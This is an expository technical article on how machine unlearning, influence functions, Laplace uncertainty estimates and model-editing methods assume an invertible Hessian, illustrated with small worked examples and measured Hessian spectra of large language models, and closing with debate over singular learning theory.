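# Invertible-Hessian assumptions in machine unlearning, model editing and uncertainty estimation

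## What does it mean to assume an invertible Hessian, and which tools assume it?

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to its weights. It describes how the loss curves around the weights at which training stopped. Several AI safety tools use this curvature to estimate how sure a model is of an answer, trace an answer back to the training examples behind it, remove the influence of training examples, or change one behaviour while leaving the rest alone. Most of their textbook derivations assume that the trained weights are at the bottom of a bowl, where the loss curves upward in every direction and the Hessian is therefore invertible. The trained weights of large networks usually lie in long valleys with flat or nearly flat floors, where the Hessian either has no inverse or has one whose size is determined almost entirely by the smallest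 curvatures.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

The loss is the sum, over the training examples, of a penalty for the distance between the network's output and the right answer. For numerical outputs, the usual penalty is squared error. For a choice among classes or possible next words, it is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right one. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains that both are negative log-likelihoods. With squared error, the output is the centre of a Gaussian with unit variance, and with cross-entropy, it is a set of scores that determine the probability of each class. A network with either loss therefore defines a probability distribution over possible labels.

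The gradient collects the first derivatives of the loss, one per weight. At a minimum it is zero. With d weights the Hessian H is a symmetric d × d matrix, and its d eigenvectors are perpendicular axes in the space of weights. The eigenvalue that belongs to an axis is the curvature of the loss along it. Cutting the Taylor expansion of the loss after the second-order term gives the local quadratic model,

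L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*),

where w\* stands for the trained weights and the first-order term has dropped out because the gradient there is zero. In this model a move of length t along an axis with curvature λ costs ½λt².

At a minimum, no curvature is negative. If none is zero either, H has an inverse, the quadratic model has a single lowest point, and the minimum is isolated, meaning no other minimum lies arbitrarily close to it. The inverse has the same axes as H but replaces each curvature λ with 1/λ, so 2 becomes ½ and 0.001 becomes 1,000. Zero has no reciprocal, so a Hessian with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse and is called degenerate, or singular. A Hessian with eigenvalues that are close to zero but not equal to it is nearly degenerate. A flat direction is one along which the curvature is zero or close to it.

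### Two weights and a curve of minima

Two weights in a row are enough to break the assumption. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and train it on one example that pairs the input 1 with the output 1. The loss is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)².

It is zero wherever ab = 1: at (1,1), at (2,½), at (10,0.1) and at every point of the curve between them. None of these minima is isolated. The second derivatives are b² and a² on the diagonal of the Hessian and 2ab − 1 off it, so at (1,1)

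H = [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

The Hessian has eigenvalue 2 along (1,1), which raises both weights together, and eigenvalue 0 along (1,−1), which raises one weight and lowers the other. Moving a distance t along the second direction gives a = 1 + t/√2 and b = 1 − t/√2. Their product is 1 − t²/2, so the loss is ½(t²/2)² = t⁴/8. In the local quadratic model, the loss stays at 0 for every t.

The discrepancy hardly matters for short moves. At t = 0.1 the actual loss is 0.0000125, against about 0.0107 for an equally long move in the steep direction. But at t = 1 it is 0.125, and at t = 2 it is 2, four times the loss of a network that always outputs zero. The loss rises because the straight line leaves the curved valley. At (2,½) the flat direction is proportional to (4,−1), and the steep curvature has risen from 2 to 4.25, although the network computes the same function as at (1,1).

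Larger networks have this freedom in many places. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and otherwise outputs zero, so scaling up its incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing ones by the same factor doesn't change the network's output. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that for feedforward ReLU networks, the Hessian of the expected loss is not invertible at any set of weights that reproduces the true distribution.

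Their framework, singular learning theory, replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the region of good weights shrinks as the tolerated loss is lowered. The coefficient equals half the number of weights if the Hessian is invertible, and is usually smaller if not. In the two-weight network it is ½ instead of 1, because only one of the two directions changes the fit. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter would shrink the area around an isolated minimum in two dimensions to a hundredth of its size, but it shrinks the strip along ab = 1 only to a tenth.

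### What the implicit function theorem guarantees

To predict what training would have produced from slightly different data, we need the minimum to move predictably when the data change. The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which it does. Suppose the weights solve a system with as many equations as weights, and the equations depend smoothly on an outside quantity ε. If the matrix of derivatives of the equations with respect to the weights is invertible at the solution, then for every slightly different ε there is exactly one solution nearby, and it moves smoothly as ε changes.

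Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive the classical result on training data from this theorem. Their system of equations is the condition that the gradient be zero, so the matrix of derivatives is the Hessian. Let ε reduce the weight of one example with loss ℓ, so that the total loss becomes L − εℓ. The gradient must stay zero as the minimum moves. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives H (dw/dε) − ∇ℓ = 0, and therefore

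dw/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓ.

The argument does not require the loss to be convex, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the belief that it does a prevalent misconception. A loss may have many minima, and the theorem can be used to track any minimum where the Hessian is invertible.

An isolated minimum does not satisfy the assumption if the curvature there is zero. For example, the loss x⁴/4 has its only minimum at 0. Subtracting εx moves the minimum to the cube root of ε, so ε = 0.001 moves it by 0.1, and the rate at which it moves with ε is infinite at ε = 0.

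In the two-weight valley, changing the target output from 1 to 1 + ε moves the minima to the curve ab = 1 + ε, and the equations don't determine which of them the old minimum (1,1) becomes. A pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues, gives the velocity (½,½), straight across the valley to the nearest new minimum. Adding any multiple of (1,−1) to this velocity gives another solution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of stochastic gradient descent in a valley has the same form, with the pseudo-inverse solution plus a component along the flat directions that generally depends on the history of the run. Their proof requires, among other things, that ∇ℓ have no component along the flat directions.

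A small penalty on large weights, ½ε(a² + b²), violates that requirement almost everywhere on the curve. However small ε is, the only minimum with positive weights is now at a = b = √(1 − ε). A network that had settled at (2, ½) must move about 1.1 to reach it, even if the change in the loss is arbitrarily small. At this minimum the Hessian is invertible, with eigenvalues 2 − 2ε and 2ε, so the theorem applies again. But with ε = 0.0005, the inverse multiplies a vector's component along the nearly flat direction by 1,000.

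*Ensuring Semantics in Weights of Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) relies on the theorem and checks its condition on actual networks, each of which encodes a single image or shape. It reports Hessians for five datasets. On training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the smallest singular value (for a Hessian, the size of the eigenvalue nearest zero) was about 0.00003. The paper treats the Hessian as invertible because this value exceeds the rounding unit of 32-bit arithmetic, about 0.00000012. The theorem's condition is then met, but the inverse magnifies small errors in the gradient along one direction about 33,000-fold.

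### Stand-ins for the Hessian

Practitioners rarely invert the exact Hessian of a large network and use substitutes instead. With a billion weights, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries. In practice it is also usually indefinite, meaning it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, as Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025). One reason for the negative eigenvalues is stopping training before the gradient reaches zero.

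The Gauss–Newton matrix is the most common substitute for the Hessian. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to the weights gives two terms. The first is JᵀMJ, summed over the examples, where J holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights and M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The second multiplies the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which reflect the network's remaining errors, by the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first term. It has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, which holds for squared error and cross-entropy.

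The effect of the omission depends on how well the model fits the data. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix by a quantity that shrinks with the model's errors, and the gap is zero at a perfect fit. For the two-weight network, the matrices are equal at (1,1), where the fit is perfect. At (½,½), where the output is ¼ instead of 1, the Hessian has curvature −0.25 along (1,1) and 0.75 along (1,−1), while the Gauss–Newton matrix has 0.5 and 0 in the same directions.

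The Fisher information matrix is an average over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Each label contributes the outer product of its log-likelihood gradient with itself. For the usual losses, the matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, because the second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label.

The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data instead of labels drawn from the model. Kunstner and colleagues argue that, despite its name, it is not an estimate of the Fisher and need not contain any useful information about curvature. For example, at (1,1) the two-weight network fits its one label exactly, so the gradient vanishes and the empirical Fisher is the zero matrix, while the Fisher is still [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Kunstner and colleagues also note that third parties have re-implemented elastic weight consolidation, a method for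 keeping old skills through new training, with the empirical Fisher. On the valley floor, where the empirical Fisher is zero, that version would not protect old skills against weight changes in any direction, including the steep one.

For large networks, these matrices also need to be compressed. K-FAC approximates each layer's block of the matrix as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then refines the eigenvalues. *Under the Influence* (2026) applies K-FAC to the Gauss–Newton matrix because the Hessian is intractable and may not be positive definite.

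The Gauss–Newton matrix can also have zero eigenvalues, and at (1,1) it is exactly as degenerate as the Hessian it replaces. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) calls the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices positive-definite surrogates, but by construction they are only guaranteed to be positive semi-definite, which allows eigenvalues of zero. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses this weaker term for the Fisher. Adding a positive constant γ to every eigenvalue, which is called damping, makes the matrices invertible, but the answer then depends on γ.

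### Three ways to use curvature

The tools use the curvature matrix in different ways, and a zero eigenvalue causes a different problem for each tool.

Influence functions and Newton unlearning both multiply a gradient by the inverse Hessian. An influence function uses the formula for dw/dε above to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, describe tracing a model's behaviour to its training data as a foundational problem for interpretability and safety, and call the classical formula ill-defined for networks with non-invertible Hessians. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, assume that the Hessian is positive definite, and therefore invertible.

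Newton unlearning starts from a request to delete data, for instance under the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law. The data to be removed are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that first builds the local quadratic model of the loss on the retain set. It then takes a Newton step to the model's lowest point by subtracting H⁻¹g from the weights, where g is the gradient of the loss on the retain set.

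Laplace approximations and Fisher forgetting use the inverse Hessian to set the width of a distribution over weights. A Laplace approximation replaces the unknown distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with H⁻¹ as its covariance. The variation in predictions across weights drawn from this Gaussian serves as a measure of uncertainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the technique in training on human preferences. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes it as a pragmatic estimate around one trained solution, since the Gaussian shape comes from truncating the Taylor expansion, not from anything known about the network. Fisher forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed in 2020, adds random noise to the weights to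 mask traces of the forget set, with more noise where the curvature on the retain set is low.

Elastic weight consolidation and low-curvature editing use the matrix without inverting it. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to each weight during new training in proportion to that weight's diagonal entry in the old task's Fisher matrix. Low-curvature editing changes a fact or behaviour by moving the weights only in directions that have little effect on other capabilities. For example, *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a projection to remove from each update the directions in which the loss on a set of capability examples curves strongly.

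| Tool | Safety use | Matrix it needs | Inverts it? | Where the assumption enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Trace a behaviour to training data | Hessian of the training loss; in practice a damped Gauss–Newton matrix | Yes, times a gradient | Implicit function theorem: one nearby minimum that moves smoothly |
| Newton unlearning | Delete data on request | Hessian on the retain set | Yes, times a gradient | The quadratic model must have a single lowest point |
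| Laplace approximation | Estimate a model's uncertainty | Hessian of the loss; in practice Gauss–Newton or Fisher | Yes, as a covariance | The Gaussian must have finite width in every direction |
| Fisher forgetting | Erase traces of data | Fisher on the retain set | Yes, as a noise scale | The noise must be finite in every direction |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Keep earlier training, such as safety training, through later training | Diagonal of the Fisher on the old task | No | The quadratic penalty must match the true cost of a move |
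| Low-curvature editing | Correct facts or remove unsafe behaviour | Gauss–Newton matrix on capability data | No | Directions of low curvature must be harmless over the length of the edit |

Methods that invert the Hessian often also assume that the gradient at the trained weights is zero. Ikram and colleagues avoid this second assumption by measuring damage to capabilities with a Bregman divergence. The divergence subtracts the part of the change in loss that is linear in the network's outputs, so its gradient at the starting weights is zero and its second-order term is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix, whether or not training had converged. The zero eigenvalues remain, so the matrix still can't be inverted.

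When a tool multiplies a gradient by the inverse Hessian, the harm from small or zero curvature in a direction depends on the gradient's component along it. A component of 0.01 produces a step of 0.005 if the curvature is 2, a step of 10 if it is 0.001, and no defined step if it is zero. If the gradient has no component along the flat direction, the zero curvature does no harm and the pseudo-inverse is enough. This is true of the two-weight network's predictions, whose gradients at (1,1) are all multiples of (1,1). A quantity that depends on a and b separately may have a gradient with a component along the flat direction.

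A covariance or a noise scale can't avoid the problem this way, because random draws spread in every direction at once. In the network with the small weight penalty, ε = 0.0005, the flat direction has a curvature of 0.001, so the Laplace approximation gives it a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. One standard deviation out, the loss rises by 0.5 under the local quadratic model, but the true rise is about 125,000, nearly all of it from the t⁴/8 term. Without the penalty, the variance would be infinite and there would be no Gaussian to draw from.

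Flat directions don't cause blow-ups in methods that never invert the Hessian, and they can even be useful. Ikram and colleagues rely on them because each one leaves room for an edit. But the quadratic model itself can fail. A constraint built from the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1]] allows movement of any length along (1,−1) without penalty, even though the loss grows as t⁴/8. Elastic weight consolidation makes a different error because it keeps only the diagonal. Both diagonal entries are 1, so it penalizes a step along the flat direction (1,−1) as much as an equally long step along the steep direction (1,1).

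## Are the Hessians of trained networks really degenerate?

A trained network's Hessian has some eigenvalues that are provably zero, because the architecture allows certain weights to change together without changing the output. Far more eigenvalues are very small, and no measurement has yet shown whether these are also exactly zero in large networks.

### Where flat directions come from

At a minimum of the loss, a ReLU network's Hessian has an exact zero eigenvalue for each hidden unit. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights u by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights v by c leaves the network's output unchanged. If the weights start at a minimum, they therefore stay at a minimum as c varies, and the gradient is zero along the whole path. At c = 1 the path runs in the direction (u, −v). The Hessian times this direction is the rate at which the gradient changes along the path, which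 is zero, so (u, −v) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. A network for MNIST digits with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights, including biases, but only 100 exact zeros of this kind.

Language models have similar symmetries. Their normalisation layers multiply each coordinate of the signal by a learned scale s, which is then multiplied by a weight w, and only the product sw matters. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) derives the Hessian for a simplified quadratic loss in these products. As in the two-weight network, each coordinate contributes a 2 × 2 block, which at the minimum is [[s², sw], [sw, w²]], with eigenvalues s² + w² and 0. Attention heads, which let a transformer combine information from different words, multiply a query matrix by a key matrix. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged,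 so a head with 64-dimensional queries, as in the original transformer, has 64² = 4,096 flat directions.

Too little data also leaves directions flat. Each training example adds to the Gauss–Newton matrix a term whose rank is at most the number of outputs. For cross-entropy the limit is one lower, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss. With 1,000 training images, the MNIST network's Gauss–Newton matrix therefore has at most 9,000 non-zero eigenvalues, and at least 70,510 are zero. With all 60,000 images, the limit rises to 540,000 and no longer forces any eigenvalue to be zero. But similar images constrain nearly the same directions, so many eigenvalues can still be tiny.

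Other directions go flat during training. If a ReLU unit's input becomes negative on every training example, the unit outputs zero on all of them, and small changes to its weights don't affect the training loss. One such dead unit in the MNIST network makes 795 directions flat. In networks without ReLU units, directions go flat when the weight matrices lose rank. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) derives exact formulas for the Hessian's rank in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities between layers, and interprets the rank as an effective number of parameters.

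*Depth, Not Data* (2026) counts the non-zero eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix for a deep linear network whose layers stay aligned during training. There are exactly r(d₀ + d₁ − r) of them for a network with d₀ inputs, d₁ outputs and rank r. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank 10, there are 1,900, however many layers the network has. The 100 largest exceed the other 1,800 by a factor of roughly the number of layers. Even with a single hidden layer of 100 units, this network has 20,000 weights, so more than 90% of the directions in weight space are flat.

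Stopping before convergence can instead make some curvatures negative, because the error-dependent part of the Hessian, which the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out, is still present. Ikram and colleagues note that developers typically stop training language models before convergence to avoid overfitting. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) states that the error-dependent part vanishes for cross-entropy when the model can match the true distribution and the weights are at the optimum for that whole distribution rather than for a finite sample from it.

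Stopping training early also removes some of the Hessian's exact zero eigenvalues. In the rescaling example, the Hessian times (u, −v) becomes (−gᵤ, gᵥ), where gᵤ and gᵥ are the gradients for the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The loss is still constant along the path, but (u, −v) is no longer an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps its zero eigenvalue because it depends only on how the outputs change, and they don't change along the path. Accordingly, Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at all non-trivial weights, whether or not they are a minimum.

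Weight decay removes some of these zeros. It adds a penalty ½δ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and this raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by δ. Dead directions get a curvature of δ, and directions that the data don't constrain get about δ. Rescaling directions get 2δ, because the penalty also moves the minimum to a point where the data loss itself has curvature δ along them. Negative curvatures become positive only if their magnitude is less than δ.

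Weight decay leaves some of an attention head's flat directions flat. Rotating the head's queries and keys together changes neither the output nor the sum of the squared weights. Of the head's 4,096 flat directions, 2,016 correspond to these rotations and still have a curvature of exactly zero at the penalised minimum. The data loss has a curvature of −δ along them there, which cancels the δ from the penalty.

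The benefit also depends on how a tool computes the Hessian. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. A tool that computes the Hessian of the plain loss therefore leaves out δ unless the user adds it.

### Measurements on small networks

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) compared eigenvalues before and after training and called the Hessian "very singular". It attributed the bulk of eigenvalues near zero to surplus weights, and the few large ones to the input data. It also warned that much theory and methodology assumes an invertible Hessian and needs modification before use on neural networks. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) found the same division into a bulk near zero and a few outliers.

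In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) estimated a smoothed density of eigenvalues for networks with more than ten million weights. Their method replaces each eigenvalue with a narrow Gaussian, so zeros merge with any eigenvalues closer to zero than the Gaussian's width. They argue that a narrow enough Gaussian preserves all the practically relevant information. That is reasonable for choosing a learning rate, which depends on the large eigenvalues. But when a tool inverts the Hessian, a curvature of 0.000001 produces a value 1,000 times larger than a curvature of 0.001 does, and a smoothed density may show both curvatures as the same peak.

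Bui and colleagues plotted the Hessian's eigenvalues and rank for a two-layer convolutional network with 20,728 weights, trained on the clothing images in FashionMNIST. The eigenvalues drop off quickly and many are zero, and the rank declined during training in three random runs. A shortage of data cannot explain the zeros, since FashionMNIST has 60,000 training images in ten classes, enough for far more than 20,728 non-zero eigenvalues. Bui and colleagues connect the decline to the rank formulas of Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, in which the effective number of parameters shrinks as training proceeds.

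A matrix's numerical rank depends on the cut-off below which its eigenvalues count as zero. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, found that the spectra of well-trained networks follow a power law, with the k-th largest eigenvalue proportional to a fixed negative power of k. Such a spectrum has no gap where a cut-off would naturally go. If the k-th eigenvalue were 100/k, for instance, the rank would be 1,000 with a cut-off of 0.1 and 100,000 with a cut-off of 0.001.

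### Measurements on language models

Computing every eigenvalue of the Hessian is infeasible for a model with billions of weights. Researchers instead use the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector, starting with a random one and using each result to form the next. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients and doesn't require forming the full matrix. Ten rounds give ten values that summarize the spectrum, each with an estimate of the share of eigenvalues it represents.

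*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) applied this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from a larger one. On Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, the ten values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000, but a single value, 0.0145, had practically all the weight. The other nine together had a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to roughly 50 of the 70 billion directions. On a set of news articles, the dominant value was 0.0000011. These shares are rough, since they come from a single random vector for each dataset.

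The large negative eigenvalues mean that the weights are not at a minimum of the measured loss, since the loss curves steeply downward in some directions. When a model's training data are secret, it is hard to tell whether this is a property of the model or of the data. Granziol therefore also measured Pythia-12B, an open model trained on a public dataset, the Pile. The negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample of the Pile grew, but they remained on a Wikipedia dataset that Granziol treats as outside the training data. The Pile includes a copy of English Wikipedia, so that dataset may not be entirely outside the training data.

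Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended the measurements to OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and again found very large negative eigenvalues on Wikitext. They take these as evidence that the model has not memorised the text, but call the result only indicative because they don't know how OpenAI trained the model. Someone who applies an inverse-Hessian formula to such a model without its training data has to measure the loss on other text, and that loss may have no minimum near the model's weights.

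The methods work only within a limited range. Granziol and Juarev estimate each Hessian product from the difference between two gradients a small step apart. For Pythia-160M, isolated large eigenvalues stood out with steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. With a step of 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Using 30 times as much of the Pile did not noticeably change the spectrum. The spectrum of Pythia-1.4B was also fairly consistent for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001.

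They also tested whether a model's layers can be treated separately, as K-FAC does. For the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model, they compared the full Hessian's effect on each layer with that of the layer's own block. The relative error averaged 0.94, and the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.31. For a 1.3-billion-weight coding model during fine-tuning, the error was 1.21 and the similarity 0.004. A layer-by-layer matrix can therefore have quite different flat directions from the Hessian. The test does not show how accurate the same approximation would be for the Gauss–Newton matrix, which lacks the Hessian's term that depends on the model's errors.

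Ikram and colleagues cite *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) as part of the evidence that pretrained networks are sharp in a few directions and flat in the rest. The study covers models with up to 7 billion weights, but it supports only the first half of that claim. Its measure is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would increase the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, this equals an average of the curvatures in different directions, each weighted by the squared gradient along that direction. Flat directions add almost nothing to the average, so we can't tell from it how many there are.

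### Exact zeros or very small curvatures?

Granziol leaves open whether the huge peak near zero consists of exact zeros or very small values. The dominant value for the 70-billion-weight model, 0.0000011, is about ten times the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, a gap Granziol finds uncomfortable. But rounding errors in a matrix product grow with the matrix's largest eigenvalue. For an eigenvalue of size 72,000, the error bound Granziol quotes for a single Lanczos step is about 0.013, roughly 10,000 times the dominant value. The measured value is also an average over billions of eigenvalues, in which positive and negative ones may cancel.

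The size of the Hessian's entries doesn't determine whether it is degenerate either. In one randomly chosen column for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, 99.8% of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸, but a matrix this large can have eigenvalues much larger than its entries. For a symmetric matrix of that size with independent random entries of typical size 10⁻⁹, random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between about −0.0004 and 0.0004.

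Granziol remarks that the distinction between zero and near-zero curvature matters little for compressing a model, where very flat directions are as good as exactly flat ones. It matters a great deal for a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with exactly zero curvature but multiplies the gradient by a million along a direction with curvature 10⁻⁶. Bui and colleagues note that in unlearning, near-zero eigenvalues alongside the exact zeros can make the pseudo-inverse's update extremely large.

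### Measuring degeneracy by volume

In singular learning theory, the learning coefficient is the exponent in a law about volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number that Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, call the local multiplicity, and c is a constant. For a bowl in d dimensions, the region is an ellipsoid whose width along an axis with curvature h is proportional to √(ε/h). Multiplying the d widths gives ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The curvatures themselves only affect c. Lowering one of them from 1 to 0.0001 makes the region 100 times larger at every tolerance and leaves the exponent as it was.

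The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² is at most ε when ab differs from 1 by at most √(2ε). For a fixed a, b can therefore lie in an interval of length 2√(2ε)/a. Integrating this length from a = ½ to a = 2 gives an area of 2√(2ε)·ln 4, or about 3.9·√ε, which confirms the coefficient of ½ and gives m = 1. Counting ½ for each non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the same coefficient.

Now suppose the right output is 0 instead of 1, so that the loss is ½(ab)². Its minima form a cross made up of the two axes a = 0 and b = 0. At the centre of the cross all the second derivatives, b², a² and 2ab, are zero. The Hessian is the zero matrix, and counting non-zero eigenvalues gives a coefficient of 0, as if the volume did not shrink at all. In fact the condition is |ab| ≤ √(2ε), and within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 this region has area

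V(ε) = 4√(2ε) · (1 + ½ ln(1/(2ε))).

The coefficient is again ½, but the logarithm makes m equal to 2. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ shrinks the area from about 0.30 to 0.043, a factor of 7. Without the logarithm, the factor would be 10. This case matters in practice because weight decay pulls the weights toward the centre of the cross.

*Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) gives an example in which counting free directions picks the wrong minimum. The loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. For small enough ε, the weights with loss below ε fill more volume near the origin than near the line, even though the line has a free direction and the origin is an isolated point. This is because the loss near the origin grows only as the eighth power of the distance, which gives a learning coefficient λ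 of ¼, against ½ for the line. In general, half the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues is only a lower bound on λ, because directions of zero curvature in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically still add to λ.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For a real network nobody can compute the volume directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient from how much the loss rises when noise pushes the weights away from the minimum. They draw weights w with probability proportional to

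exp(−nL(w)/log n − ½κ‖w − w\*‖²),

where n is the number of training examples, L the average loss and w\* the trained weights. The term with κ keeps the samples near w\*. The estimate is the average of nL(w) − nL(w\*) over the samples, divided by log n. To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, in which every step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, moves slightly back toward w\* and adds random noise.

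If the loss is quadratic, one can work out what each direction adds to the estimate. A direction with curvature h contributes

½ · h / (h + κ·log(n)/n).

With κ = 1 and 60,000 examples, the second term in the denominator is about 0.0002. Directions with much higher curvature than this contribute ½ each, and directions with much lower curvature contribute almost nothing, even if their curvature isn't exactly zero. The estimate therefore depends on n. For the two-weight network with a small weight penalty, whose curvatures are 2 and 0.001, it is 0.56 with 1,000 examples and 0.99 with a million, ignoring the bend of the valley.

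On small models with known coefficients, the estimates of Lau and colleagues were often too low but mostly in the right order. For example, the true value for a model whose output is proportional to w₁w₂² is 0.25, and the average estimate was 0.14. Lau and colleagues aim for the right order rather than exact values, and report that too strong a pull toward w\* can distort the result. For a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights trained on MNIST, the estimates averaged about 1,000, while an invertible Hessian would give 950,000. The estimates were lower for networks trained with an optimiser that seeks out broad minima than for those trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

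An estimate of 1,000 means that about 2,000 directions have enough curvature to be detectable at the scale of the sampling. The other 1,898,000 are not necessarily exactly flat. If symmetries were the only source of flatness, the coefficient would be much higher. Cullen and colleagues derive a formula for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. With K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution has λ = K(d + p − 1)/2, as long as K is not too large. Each unit has d + p weights and loses one direction to rescaling, so with 194 inputs and 97 outputs, 290 of every 291 directions remain. Special solutions can have a lower coefficient, for instance if several units duplicate each other.

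Cullen and colleagues also followed the estimated coefficient in networks learning addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. These networks showed grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right. The estimates, computed from the training data alone, tracked the onset of generalisation and varied with how severe the delay was. They interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. They stress that the theory addresses which solution is statistically preferable, while the optimiser determines when the network reaches it.

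### Does the theory hold for finite data?

The volume law becomes exact as ε approaches zero. Since n examples can only resolve differences in loss of about 1/n, this is also the limit of unlimited data. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorem but doubts that real networks are close to this limit. With very many weights, reaching it could take exponentially many examples. The theorem also requires exact degeneracy, which almost any imperfection in the network's fit to the data destroys.

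The cross of minima illustrates the second point. If the right output is 0.001 instead of 0, the minima lie on the curve ab = 0.001, which has no crossing. At the point nearest the centre, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.002 and 0, whereas both were 0 at the centre of the cross. The only remaining flat direction comes from rescaling, a symmetry of the architecture that doesn't depend on the data. Vaintrob accepts that such symmetries exist but considers their effect small compared with the degeneracy that experiments appear to find.

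In this example, the limit misleads only at extreme precision. With a correct output of 0.001, the centre of the cross has a loss of 0.0000005, so it would take about two million examples to distinguish this case from the exact cross. With far fewer, the exact cross is a good description. Vaintrob argues that large networks have no comparable range of dataset sizes. The description works if some curvatures are clearly large and the rest are clearly negligible. In a power-law spectrum, there are always directions in between, and more data keeps moving directions from the negligible group to the large one. The estimated coefficient then keeps changing with n instead of settling on the theory's value.

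Vaintrob offers two cases. The first is grokking on modular addition, where a different theory, mean-field theory, predicts the network's behaviour and experiments confirm it. In that theory, each neuron's weights are approximately an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The leading term in the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the model evidence, is then a fixed amount per neuron and does not come from a singularity. The second case is factoring a weight matrix into two smaller ones. The singular values of real weight matrices roughly follow a power law with an exponent between −0.5 and −0.3. According to Vaintrob, setting the small singular values to zero and applying singular learning theory gives the wrong answer even for how the free energy grows with n. The essay states this result without showing the calculation, so it is weaker evidence than the first case.

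*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) independently makes a related objection. With unlimited data, a model without singularities would end up at a single point, so the theory needs singularities to explain why a region of weights remains plausible. But with limited data and training, a region remains plausible even without singularities, and large models could often still learn much more.

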